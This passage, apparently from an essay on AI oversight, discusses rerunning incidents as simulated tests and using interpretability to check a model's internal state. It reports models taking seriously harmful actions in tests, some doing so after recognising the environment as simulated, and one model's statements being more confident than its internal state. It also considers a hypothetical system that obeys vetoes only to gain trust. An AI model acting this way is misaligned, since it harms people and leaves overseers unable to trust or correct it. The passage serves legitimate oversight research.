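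The drawback is that each rerun is itself a simulation. In Anthropic's tests of this kind, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In the test that reconstructed the worst incident, the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. OpenAI also says that reruns are never exact, partly because a model's choices vary at random.

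Researchers can also examine the numerical activity inside a model for signs that its stated reasons differ from its internal state. If this worked well, it would address the signalling problem, because a system that obeyed vetoes only to gain trust would differ internally from one that meant to keep the agreement, even if their records were identical. So far the evidence is thin. Anthropic says only that its analysis of Mythos 5 "weakly" suggests that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Its researchers also knew which episode to examine and what to look for. The council would have to detect an intention that the system had not yet acted on, in a model more capable than any that people have studied this way.
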